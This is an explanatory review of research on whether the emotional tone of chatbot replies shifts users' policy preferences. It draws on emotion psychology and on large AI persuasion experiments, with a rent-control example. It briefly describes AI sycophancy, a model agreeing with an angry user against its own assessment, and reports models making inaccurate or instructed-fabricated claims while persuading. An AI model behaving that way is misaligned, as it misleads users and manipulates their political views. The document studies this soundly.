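# Emotional tone in AI outputs and its effect on users' policy preferences

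## What emotional tone is and how it could reach a policy opinion

*Emotional tone* is the feeling a text expresses through wording and emphasis, as distinct from the claims it makes. Some users ask conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT about politics, and every answer has a tone, whether calm, alarmed, warm or indignant. Psychologists who study emotion have given reasons to think that tone could change which policies people support, even when the facts and arguments stay the same, but research on AI persuasion gives reasons to doubt this.

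### One question, two replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews 112 studies, according to *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024), a summary by the National Association of Home Builders, a trade body with a stake in the subject. Rents fall in the homes that the policy covers and rise in the others. Smart Cities Dive, a news site on city policy, reported that 11 of 16 studies found less new construction and 12 of 16 found a smaller total supply of housing.

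A calm reply might read:

> Rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers, but rents in uncontrolled homes tend to rise. Of 16 studies of new construction, 11 found a decrease, as did 12 of 16 studies of total housing supply. A city short of homes should probably not adopt rent control.

And an indignant one:

> Rent control does lower rents in the homes it covers, but rents in uncontrolled homes tend to rise! Reading this research is maddening. Of 16 studies of new construction, 11 found less of it. Of 16 studies of total supply, 12 found a drop! A city that is short of homes should probably not adopt rent control.

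The texts differ in tone but present the same four findings in the same order. They also take the same stance, meaning the side a text supports. Their framing, meaning the aspect of a question a text puts first, is nearly the same. A different framing would open with a family that can now afford to stay in its flat, or with a newcomer who cannot find one.

Changing only the tone takes some effort, though. The "probably" sounds awkward in the indignant version, and most writers would cut it. That would make the recommendation firmer, so the two replies would differ in stance as well. The repeated "Twelve!" is a borderline case because it adds no fact but emphasizes one finding, which is close to framing.

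A text's tone can also be the opposite of its stance. Mohammad (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of methods for detecting emotion in text, gives the example of a 2012 tweet predicting that Mitt Romney would be a terrible president. The wording is negative, but the person who wrote it probably favoured Romney's opponent, Barack Obama. Tone is also separate from subject matter. Mohammad points out that a newsreader can report that a war has created a refugee crisis without expressing any sadness. Similarly, the reply can calmly report a drop in housing supply, even though this is bad news for anyone looking for a flat.

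The emotion in a text also doesn't determine what its reader feels. Mohammad notes that people on opposite sides of a debate react differently to the same sentence. The indignant reply might anger one reader and make another roll their eyes.

### Terms for emotions

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. *Valence* is how positive or negative an expressed or felt emotion is. *Arousal* is how activated or calm it is. For example, anger is high in arousal and sadness is low.

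Two scales are not enough to distinguish some emotions. Anger and fear are both negative and high in arousal, yet according to *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, they push judgements about risk in opposite directions because anger comes with a sense of certainty and control that fear lacks. So researchers also work with *discrete emotions*, each with its own name and typical way of judging a situation. In the table below, the judgements for anger, fear and sadness follow *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, and the entry for hope follows ordinary usage.

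| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Typical judgement | How a reply might sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Negative | High | Other people caused this and could have acted otherwise | "Twelve of 16 studies, and still nobody listens!" |
| Fear | Negative | High | Something bad may happen, and it is hard to predict or control | "What if the building stops?" |
| Sadness | Negative | Low | Something is lost, and circumstances are to blame | "Fewer homes, again." |
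| Hope | Positive | Varies | A good outcome is possible but not certain | "There is still time to get this right." |

A *mood* is more diffuse than an emotion and needs no particular trigger.

Lerner and colleagues also sort emotions by their source. An *integral emotion*, such as fear of losing money when choosing between investments, comes from the matter being judged. An *incidental emotion*, such as nerves about a speech on the same day, comes from something unrelated. The researchers regard integral emotions as a defensible input to a decision and incidental ones as irrelevant. The anger that an indignant reply stirs up is not clearly either kind. It is about rent control, but some of its intensity comes from the wording, since readers of the calm reply learned the same things and may have felt much less anger.

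Users often express emotion before the model replies. Suppose a user is furious because their landlord has just raised the rent by a third. A model that responds with the same emotion, calling the increase a disgrace, is using *emotional mirroring*. *Emotional validation* means telling users that their feelings are understandable, without necessarily endorsing their judgement. A model can write that such an increase would upset anyone and still report what the 16 studies found. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when its own assessment differs. A model that gave the calm reply to one user and told the furious one that rent control is obviously the answer would be sycophantic, even if its tone were even throughout.

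### Which opinion a study measures

A *policy preference* is how far a person supports or opposes a stated policy, usually measured on a scale from 0 to 100. For instance, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed participants a policy and asked, "Do you oppose or support this policy?", with 0 for strong opposition and 100 for strong support. They averaged this answer with answers to two other questions, on whether the policy would be a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences.

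The same literature also covers two outcomes that are easy to confuse with policy preference. Candidate preference is whom a person would vote for. Affective polarization is dislike of people in the other party, and it involves no particular policy. Someone can come to support rent control and still vote as before, or grow to loathe the other party without changing their mind on any policy.

Many studies measure only votes, only feelings about parties, or only policy preferences. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) is about support for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured attitudes to a higher minimum wage and to college tuition for immigrants without legal status. The title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) suggests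 that positions became more polarized while feelings about parties became less so. Results about votes or feelings about parties are therefore weak evidence about policy preferences.

### Three routes from tone to opinion

The simplest way tone could affect a policy opinion is through mood. A reader rating rent control may ask themselves "How do I feel about it?", a habit described in *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, and take their current mood as the answer. In that case only the mood's valence matters, meaning whether it is good or bad. An indignant reply would therefore lower support for rent control whether it argued for or against the policy, because either would leave the reader in a bad mood. The mood should also affect whatever the reader judges next, such as bus fares.

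According to the same paper, this kind of influence disappears when people learn what caused their feeling. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* concludes that vague moods carry over more easily than strong emotions, whose cause is obvious. If that is right, a slightly gloomy reply might affect a reader's judgement more than a loudly indignant one.

Emotions can also change what a reader attends to and whom they blame. According to Lerner and colleagues, an angry person tends to see a bad event as predictable and caused by other people, while a frightened person tends to see it as unpredictable. So a reader angered by the indignant reply will look for someone to blame, and the reply does not name anyone. If they blame the council that proposed rent control, their support for the policy falls. If they blame landlords, it could well rise, even though the four findings are the same. In this case, we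 can infer very little from the valence of the tone. We would need to know which emotion the reader felt and whom they already held responsible.

Trust differs from the other routes because it requires no feeling in the reader. Lerner and colleagues explain that people treat a displayed emotion as information about the speaker's motives, and trust the speaker less when they notice that the display is fake. A user might take a chatbot's indignation as a sign of conviction or bias, or find it absurd coming from a machine, and then give the findings more or less weight. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants how warmly they felt toward the chatbot separately from what they thought of the policy. Without a similar measure, researchers cannot tell this route from the others.

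The routes can also cancel each other out. Suppose the indignant reply makes readers angry at the council, which lowers support for rent control, but also makes them distrust the chatbot, which weakens its case against the policy. Average support might then hardly change, and an experiment that measured only average support would show no effect of tone.

### How researchers report effects

Researchers usually measure the *persuasive effect*, which is the difference in average opinion between people who received a message or conversation and a control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If support for rent control averages 50 in the control group and 45 among people who read the calm reply, the reply has an effect of 5 points against the policy.

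Other researchers report effects in *standard deviations*. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by it makes studies with different scales comparable. On a 0 to 100 scale of policy support, a standard deviation of 25 points is realistic; Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 25.7 before the conversations in their study began. An effect of 5 points would then be 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations.

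An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved 5 points, or that one person in ten moved 50 and the rest didn't move. When researchers call one message 25% more persuasive than another, they are comparing two effects. If the weaker message moves opinion by 8 points, the stronger one moves it by 10, a difference of 2 points.

The effect of tone is a gap of this sort. If the calm reply moves opinion by 8 points and the indignant reply by 9, tone accounts for 1 point. Gaps that small are hard to detect. By the usual rule of thumb, if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and about 10,000 per version for a 1-point gap. Asking people for their opinion beforehand reduces these numbers. So if a small experiment finds no effect of tone, there may still be a small effect.

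### Three views

One view draws on psychological research by Lerner and colleagues, who describe emotions as powerful and predictable drivers of decisions. If anger and fear change what people want done about a problem, an AI reply with an angry or fearful tone should be able to change it too, even if the reply contains no new facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that models persuade most when they fill a conversation with facts. This can be measured as *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. On this account, tone matters little in itself, but it could have an indirect effect if a model that changes its tone also changes how many facts it supplies.

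Others worry more about how an agreeable model affects a user who is already angry than about how an indignant model affects a calm one. If the model goes along with both the anger and the opinion, the user leaves the conversation surer of a judgement that nobody has tested.

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions:

- Can researchers measure or vary tone without also varying facts, framing or stance?
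- Does a chatbot's tone change how its users feel?
- When the argument stays the same, does a change of tone change policy preferences, and by how many points?
- Does a model's answer follow the emotion in the user's question? *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) takes up this one directly.
- Do effects from experiments, in which people have agreed to take part, also appear in ordinary use, where they choose what to ask and when to stop reading?
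- Should a *model specification*, a developer's published document stating how its models should behave, contain rules about tone?

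## The case that feelings change policy opinions

Psychologists and political scientists began studying how emotion affects political opinion decades before people could ask chatbots about policy. In a typical experiment, they make some participants angry and others afraid or sad, then ask everyone about the same policy. The groups' answers often differ. Three theories offer possible explanations, and they predict different effects on someone who reads an indignant or alarmed AI reply.

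### Feelings as evidence

The simplest theory, *affect-as-information*, holds that people treat their current feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, even if something else caused it. The idea that tone changes opinions by changing mood rests on this theory.

Lerner and colleagues describe two early experiments of this kind. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found in 1983 that the weather affected how satisfied people said they were with their lives, unless someone had just reminded them of the weather. In the same year, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave participants cheerful or grim newspaper stories and asked them how many people die from various causes, such as heart disease. Readers of the grim stories gave higher estimates, even for causes unrelated to the story. The second experiment is closer to reading a chatbot's reply because the mood came from a text. But the grim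 and cheerful stories differed in their facts as well as their tone.

The weather result has not held up well. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, looked for it in survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction.

Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance*, estimated that a win by the local college football team in the ten days before an American election gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote. They also surveyed people during a 2009 basketball tournament and found that surprising wins and losses affected approval of the president. The effect was smaller when the survey made people aware of why they felt as they did.

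Fowler and Montagnes (2015), in *College Football, Elections, and False-Positive Results in Observational Research*, concluded that the football result was a fluke. They found that the supposed effect was stronger in counties where people cared less about college football, and that professional games, which are more popular, had no effect. Healy and colleagues replied that critics should weigh all the evidence together, including the basketball survey. On football, Fowler and Montagnes have the better argument, because a mood effect should be strongest where the most people care about the game. Their objection does not apply to the survey, but the survey measured approval of a president rather than a policy preference.

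### Why anger and fear differ

The *appraisal* account can explain why anger and fear affect opinion differently, which mood alone can't. An appraisal is a quick judgement of a situation. Lerner and colleagues describe it using six dimensions: certainty, pleasantness, control, other people's responsibility, how much attention the situation draws and how much effort it seems to need. Anger and fear differ most in certainty and control.

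Feelings affect opinions through appraisals, which are judgments about a situation. A tenant who learns of a rent increase may judge that the landlord chose it freely, and that appraisal makes the tenant angry. The anger then inclines the tenant to look for someone to blame for the next thing, even if it is unrelated. This changes an opinion only if the opinion depends on the same kind of appraisal, which Lerner and colleagues call the matching principle. Fear, for example, should affect how likely a reader thinks it is that rent control will stop new building, because that is a question about an uncertain future, but it should have less effect on whom the reader blames.

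The best-known political test followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, a team led by psychologist Jennifer Lerner surveyed Americans aged 13 to 88 nine days after the attacks, then ran an experiment on the same people eight weeks later. Carpenter (2003), in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, puts the nationally representative sample at 973 people. Participants described what about the attacks made them most angry or most afraid. The fear group then saw a real news story about the anthrax threat, and the anger group saw one about people in some Arab countries celebrating the attacks.

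People in the fear group saw more risk in the world, and people in the anger group saw less, even for dangers unrelated to terrorism. Carpenter reports that anger increased support for deporting foreigners without valid visas, while fear led people to favour a more conciliatory foreign policy. These effects held after the researchers took participants' political leanings into account. Nearly everyone overestimated the danger. According to the Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people on average saw a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them within a year, and a 48% chance that one would directly affect the average American.

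The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about tone. The news stories contained different facts, and someone who has just read about anthrax has a reason to rate the risk higher, regardless of how they feel. The experiment also had no neutral group. Half the sample saw a frightening story and the other half saw an angering one, so we can't tell whether anger raised support for deportation or fear lowered it.

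A later experiment on 5,499 people, *Terrified or Enraged?*, deals with the first problem by separately varying the news participants saw about terror attacks and the emotion the instructions encouraged them to feel. Encouraging anger increased both the wish to punish and support for retaliation. Anger was also the most common emotion in the experiment and in social media posts after 16 real attacks in the United States. Similarly, anger does more than fear to explain why people become more conservative after an attack from outside, according to *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) from Washington University in St. Louis.

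Fear can even reduce support for tough policies. Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005), in *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, distinguish between believing that a threat is serious and feeling anxious about it. They argue that the belief usually increases support for military action, but that anxiety makes people averse to risk and may reduce that support. If they are right, an indignant AI reply about a terrorist attack and an alarmed reply about the same attack could move readers' opinions in opposite directions.

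Researchers have also tested some of the steps between feelings and policy opinions. In the experiments that Lerner and colleagues review, participants' sense of certainty and control accounted for the difference in how much risk angry and fearful people saw. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff's national study, *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, found that people prompted to feel angry about the September 11 attacks named more causes for them than people prompted to feel sad. This is consistent with the idea that anger typically leads people to ask who was responsible.

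The most recent challenge concerns the first step, from appraisal to emotion. *The limits of appraisals theory for political emotions* (2026) reports two surveys in which people recalled an emotional experience, named the emotion and rated the event on 18 appraisal dimensions. Statistical models trained to predict the emotion from the ratings did well on experiences from life in general but consistently worse on political ones, where anger, anxiety, despair and guilt had overlapping appraisal profiles.

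This doesn't undermine the finding that encouraging anger increases support for retaliation, because that experiment started from the emotion rather than the appraisal. But it does make it harder to predict which emotion a political text will produce. According to the theory, a reply that presents a housing shortage as uncertain and out of anyone's control should frighten people, but it might just as easily make them angry.

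### Anger, sadness and welfare

Researchers can separate feelings from facts more cleanly by studying incidental emotions, which have causes unrelated to the policy. Small and Lerner (2008) did this in *Emotional Policy* by asking angry, sad and neutral participants how much assistance to provide in a welfare case. Angry participants recommended less than neutral ones, and sad participants recommended more.

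Both groups were given the same information about welfare, so different facts can't explain the result. Unpleasant mood in general can't explain it either, because anger and sadness are both unpleasant but moved the recommendations in opposite directions. This study gives the most direct support of any here for the claim that a feeling can change a policy preference by itself.

In a second experiment, Small and Lerner limited how much thought participants could give the case, and the difference between angry and sad people disappeared. They conclude that the two groups had differed in how deeply they thought about the case. This fits earlier experiments by Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton, which Lerner and colleagues also review. Emotions that come with a sense of certainty, such as anger, made people rely more on whether a message came from an expert and less on the quality of its arguments.

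A user angered by a reply about rent control might rely less on what the 16 studies found and more on whether they see the chatbot as an authority. If they are skimming the reply while cooking dinner, their anger might make no difference, because they wouldn't have thought much about the studies anyway.

Experiments on incidental emotion have a mixed record when other researchers check them. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 studies of the related claim that disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, but it fell to about zero after correction for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often.

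Simone Schnall and colleagues, who had run some of the original disgust experiments, replied that the effect depends on the person and the situation, so averaging across everyone hides it. For example, they expect it mainly in people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. This prediction is reasonable, but it makes the claim much narrower. In 2020, eleven laboratories jointly repeated one of the best-known experiments, in which some participants had a bitter drink before judging moral offences, and found no effect.

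None of this refutes Small and Lerner, because they studied how anger affects the welfare payments people set, not how disgust affects their judgments of offences. But their method is similar and their study dates from the same period, so it would be unsurprising if the true effect were smaller than the one they found.

The evidence on anger, fear and risk is stronger. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Fear and anxiety tend to make people take fewer risks and anger tends to make them take more, although the size of the difference varies from task to task. Most of these tasks involve gambles or similar choices, and few involve policies, but the results do suggest that the contrast between fear and anger in the terrorism experiment was not a one-off.

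### Appeals that match the reader's emotion

In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, DeSteno, Petty and colleagues (2004) tested how people who are already sad or angry respond to a persuasive message, which the welfare study did not include. They argued for a tax increase and varied the consequences they described. Some versions warned of sad outcomes, such as vulnerable people going without care, and others of infuriating ones, such as criminals escaping justice. Sad and angry readers each found the version that matched their emotion more persuasive.

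The proposed explanation is that people's moods affect how likely they think events are. Sad people think sad events are more likely, and angry people think infuriating events are more likely. An argument like "without this tax, something terrible will happen" is therefore more persuasive to a reader who already expects that sort of thing to happen.

For a chatbot, this would mean that no single tone persuades best. An indignant case for rent control might persuade an angry tenant but not a sad one. However, DeSteno and colleagues changed the emotion of the message by changing the consequences it described. A chatbot could do the same by choosing which true facts to mention, but that would change the content and framing as well as the tone.

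### Affective intelligence theory

George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen developed *affective intelligence theory* to explain when voters rely on habit and when they reconsider. Marcus (2023) describes the current version in *Evaluating the status of theories of emotion in political science and psychology*. In this version, conscious awareness lags about half a second behind the senses, and the brain carries out several appraisals in parallel during that time, before people are aware of feeling anything.

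The theory distinguishes three emotions. Enthusiasm responds to whether one's efforts are succeeding, fear to whether anything is unfamiliar or uncertain, and anger to whether someone is breaking a norm. Each varies in degree, and all three can be active together. Marcus compares this to colour vision, an analogy he takes from the neuroscientist Jeffrey Gray. Three types of cell in the eye respond to different parts of the spectrum, but a person looking at a lemon sees a single colour.

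These appraisals then affect how a person decides. High enthusiasm or anger makes people rely more on their political habits, such as loyalty to a party. High fear makes them set those habits aside and think about the current situation, which leaves them open to persuasion.

On this theory, an emotion therefore changes how much an argument counts, but doesn't favour one side of an issue. If the indignant reply made all its readers angrier, both supporters and opponents of rent control would hold their views more firmly. Opinion would become more divided, even though average support might not move. If an alarmed reply frightened its readers, they would give the four findings more weight, and the reply would be more persuasive.

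This brings the theory close to the view that facts persuade people. A frightening tone would work by getting people to focus on the facts in a reply, so it would have little effect if the reply contained none.

Two experiments reported in PsyPost's *Study shows anger increases partisan attitudes and polarization* (2015) fit what the theory predicts about anger. In the first, angry Republicans supported the Bush administration more strongly than sad Republicans did. They also expected the average Democrat to be more critical of it, so they saw the country as more polarized. The second experiment had similar results. In January 2011, the researchers recruited 303 adults online and had them either write about a neutral memory or do a task meant to make them angry or sad. The participants then gave their opinions of controversial remarks that Sarah Palin, a Republican politician, had made after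 a mass shooting in Tucson.

The theory is harder to fit to the terrorism experiment, where anger pushed people towards tougher policies whatever their politics. On some issues, anger may have become linked to one political side. Banks and Valentino argue in *Emotional Substrates of White Racial Attitudes* that among white Americans anger has become fused with conservative ideas about race. If so, making people angry could shift opinion to the right on affirmative action and to the left on, say, bankers' pay, depending on what the public is used to being angry about.

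In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) tested the theory with campaign advertisements. During the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, he showed 286 people a news broadcast containing an advertisement for one of the candidates. He kept the script the same and changed the music and images. Uplifting music and images made viewers of a positive advertisement more eager to vote and more attached to the candidate they already preferred. Tense music and bleak images made viewers of a negative advertisement more likely to change their minds in favor of the candidate it promoted.

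Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to changing tone alone, because the words were identical. But a picture can convey a claim without words, and a grainy shot of a drug deal suggests that crime is out of control. Viewers were also choosing between candidates from the same party, and many knew little about them. Without party loyalty to guide them, they may have been unusually easy to sway.

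In *Reassessing the Role of Anxiety in Vote Choice*, Ladd and Lenz (2008) questioned the survey evidence for the theory. In election surveys, people who felt anxious about their own party's candidate were more likely to abandon that candidate, which suggested that fear made them rely less on habit. Ladd and Lenz pointed out that the dislike could come first, because someone who has stopped liking a candidate will say that the candidate makes them anxious. They also thought that anxiety might make people dislike the candidate who caused it without making them think harder.

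Brader's experiment can show that the frightening version changed viewers' opinions, because he decided who saw it. It is less useful for showing why. A viewer who turned against a candidate after hearing ominous music may have thought carefully about the script, as the theory requires, or may just have associated the candidate with something unpleasant. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test whether frightened people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones.

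A larger set of experiments raises doubts about how much this matters in a real campaign. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential election, on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by less than one percentage point. Attack advertisements were about as effective as positive ones.

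Someone who thinks emotion matters can fairly answer that voters had made up their minds about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton long before they saw the advertisements, while few people have such firm views on rent control. Coppock and colleagues also compared advertisements that differed in many ways at once, so they didn't isolate emotion. Still, if professionally made advertisements with music, pictures and different emotions vary so little in their effects, nobody should assume that small changes in an AI's tone, such as a few exclamation marks, will do more.

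Marcus himself considers the theory incomplete. It explains little about feelings once people become aware of them, and researchers measure its three appraisals through survey questions, which can only pick up traces of a process that occurs before awareness. He also warns that studying one emotion at a time can mislead, because people are often both frightened and angry after a threat, and a researcher who measures only fear may attribute the effects of anger to it. An indignant AI reply could easily worry readers as well as anger them, so researchers should ask about both emotions.

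### How long the effect lasts

Emotions usually fade quickly. Lerner and colleagues cite an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas in which anger changed participants' immediate decisions, but not those they made after a 10-minute delay. The reviewers caution that such cases may be rare, since people can hold grudges for years. But grudges usually have more serious causes than the wording of a text. If a chatbot's indignant tone changes a reader's view of rent control for only ten minutes, it won't affect how they vote next month.

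An opinion can outlast the feeling that produced it, though. Someone who angrily tells a friend that rent control is a disgrace may feel bound to defend that view after the anger has passed. To find out whether this happens, an experimenter has to ask for opinions again after a few weeks, not just check that the emotion has gone.

There is better evidence that changing how people handle their emotions can have a lasting effect. In an experiment by Eran Halperin and colleagues, some Israelis were trained in *reappraisal*, which means thinking about an upsetting event differently. Both a week and five months later, they supported conciliatory policies towards Palestinians more than a control group did, and aggressive policies less. Training teaches a skill that people can keep using, so this doesn't show that the effect of a single calm reply would last as long.

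People can also feel an emotion without letting it affect their decisions. When Lerner and others told angry participants that they would have to justify their decisions to an expert audience, anger affected how severely they punished someone less, although they felt just as angry. An indignant reply might therefore sway a user who is preparing to speak at a council meeting less than it would sway someone who is just curious.

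Lerner and colleagues doubt that more facts would have the same protective effect. They note that Americans paid close attention to questions of safety after the 2001 attacks, and emotion still altered their judgements. However, following the news is different from having the relevant studies summarized on the screen. The terrorism experiment didn't test whether well-informed people were less affected, so it could still be true that policy opinions depend mostly on information.

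### From films and memories to a chatbot's reply

Chatbots usually communicate only in words. Two experiments in *Feeling within reason* (Rebasso, 2023) tested whether words can produce anger and anxiety about political issues, the first with 1,842 people in the Netherlands and the second with 1,325. Participants read short information sheets on topics such as falling vaccination rates, pesticides in rivers and painkiller addiction. Each sheet's title and opening sentence stayed the same, while the rest varied in how certain the problem was, whether anyone could control it and whether someone was responsible.

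Naming a culprit made people angrier. One version about vaccination blamed "the reckless parents who do not vaccinate their children", while the alternative described a problem for everyone. Certainty raised anger in only one of the two experiments. Anxiety was harder to produce. Combining uncertainty with lack of control was expected to cause the most anxiety, but it had no reliable effect in the first experiment. Naming a culprit tended to reduce anxiety.

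Feelings were also fairly mild. On a scale from 0 to 100, average anger was 13 and average anxiety was 27 in the first experiment, compared with 5 and 12 in the second. The word "reckless" contributes to tone, but blaming parents is also a claim, so even here the researchers changed more than tone. They also didn't measure which policies people supported.

The table shows how each of the main experiments compares with what a test of a chatbot's tone would need.

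| Study | Source of the emotion | Did facts or claims differ? | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner's terrorism experiment | Writing about the attacks, then news stories and images | Yes | Risks and policies |
| Small and Lerner | Something unrelated to the policy | There was no persuasive message | Welfare assistance |
| DeSteno and colleagues | A mood created beforehand and a message to match it | Yes | A tax increase |
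| Brader | Music and images | Not in the script | Candidates |
| Rebasso | Short texts | Yes | Their own emotions and, in the second experiment, how certain and controllable each issue was and who was responsible |

No single experiment here used text, kept the claims the same and also measured support for a policy. Together, the experiments give good reason to think that strong feelings can change policy preferences, and that anger, fear and sadness do so differently. They are much weaker evidence that the wording of a reply can produce feelings that strong. Experiments with chatbots are needed to find out whether a chatbot's tone changes how its users feel.

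Researchers often make people angry by asking them to write about something that angered them. A tenant who types three paragraphs complaining about their landlord before asking an AI model about rent control has done much the same thing. By the time the reply appears, the tenant may already be angrier than any wording in it could make them.

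## The case that information does the persuading

Like most people, that tenant probably doesn't know what happened to rents and building in cities that adopted rent control, and a chatbot can tell them in seconds. If information accounts for nearly all persuasion, as one of the three views holds, an indignant tone should add little. The experiments behind this view are much larger than those on emotion, and their participants talked to chatbots instead of watching films or writing about memories.

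### Eight prompts compared

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants reported their policy preferences by rating their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular side, and rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

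The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, meaning written instructions:

- **Information:** present plenty of facts and evidence.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- **Storytelling:** share personal experiences and build a narrative.
- **Norms:** show that other people agree, especially similar people.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to values the person already holds.
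- **Debate:** combine techniques from speeches in the UK parliament.
- **Mega:** choose freely from all of the above.
- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy suggested.

The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt.

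Deep canvassing's poor result is surprising because human canvassers have used it successfully on doorsteps. One possible reason is that these conversations averaged seven turns, so a chatbot that spent the first few asking questions had fewer left to make its case. Tailoring didn't help much either. Giving models details about the participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, added 0.43 points on average.

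The basic prompt achieved almost four-fifths of the information prompt's effect. A model can change people's minds without being told to use facts, and the choice among these strategies mattered less than whether people had the conversation. Like the similar results for campaign advertisements, this is a reason to expect small changes in tone to have little effect.

Some participants in two of the experiments received a single 200-word message instead of a conversation, which is closer to the two rent control replies. A message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model was 41% more persuasive. A conversation has room for more facts, but it also lets the model answer a person's objections, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made it more persuasive.

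### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density to find out why some conversations persuaded more than others. They used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, 466,769 in total. Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of messages and got similar numbers.

Prompts that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more. The correlation was 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

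The 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. The researchers also randomized the prompts but not the number of claims. A model told to present evidence may also write more, sound more confident or drop emotional language, and any of these could affect the reader. The information prompt may even have been the most persuasive partly because it made the models sound more sober.

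In another part of the same study, researchers trained a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts which of several possible replies will change a person's opinion most, and used it to choose each reply. This made the study's open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of those 2.32 points. This is a rough estimate because the value of a claim may differ between models, but most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have picked replies with more relevant facts or clearer explanations, and perhaps also a more appealing tone.

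Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in their experiments, and 75% among models that received their final training from developers such as OpenAI. These figures are high for a single variable, but other variables may also matter.

"Information" here includes false claims. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims overall as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

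### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to forbid a model from using facts. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this as part of a series of election experiments, described in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. First, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments in Canada (Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki).

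*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that the American conversations moved support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The models were more persuasive when they discussed policies than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. That experiment was the only one of the four about a policy, and most people have thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

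Some of the Canadian and Polish participants talked to a model with a no-facts prompt, which instructed it to keep things general and persuade without evidence. In Canada, an ordinary pro-Poilievre conversation raised the share of people intending to vote for Poilievre by 7.20 percentage points. With the no-facts prompt, the gain was 2.46 points, about two-thirds smaller.

This drop is large, but it appeared for only one candidate. For Carney and both Polish candidates, Lin and colleagues found no reliable difference in vote choice between the two prompts. Vote choice doesn't capture people who warm to a candidate without switching to them, so the experiments may have missed real differences. But citing the Poilievre figure as the effect of removing facts means choosing the most favourable of four results.

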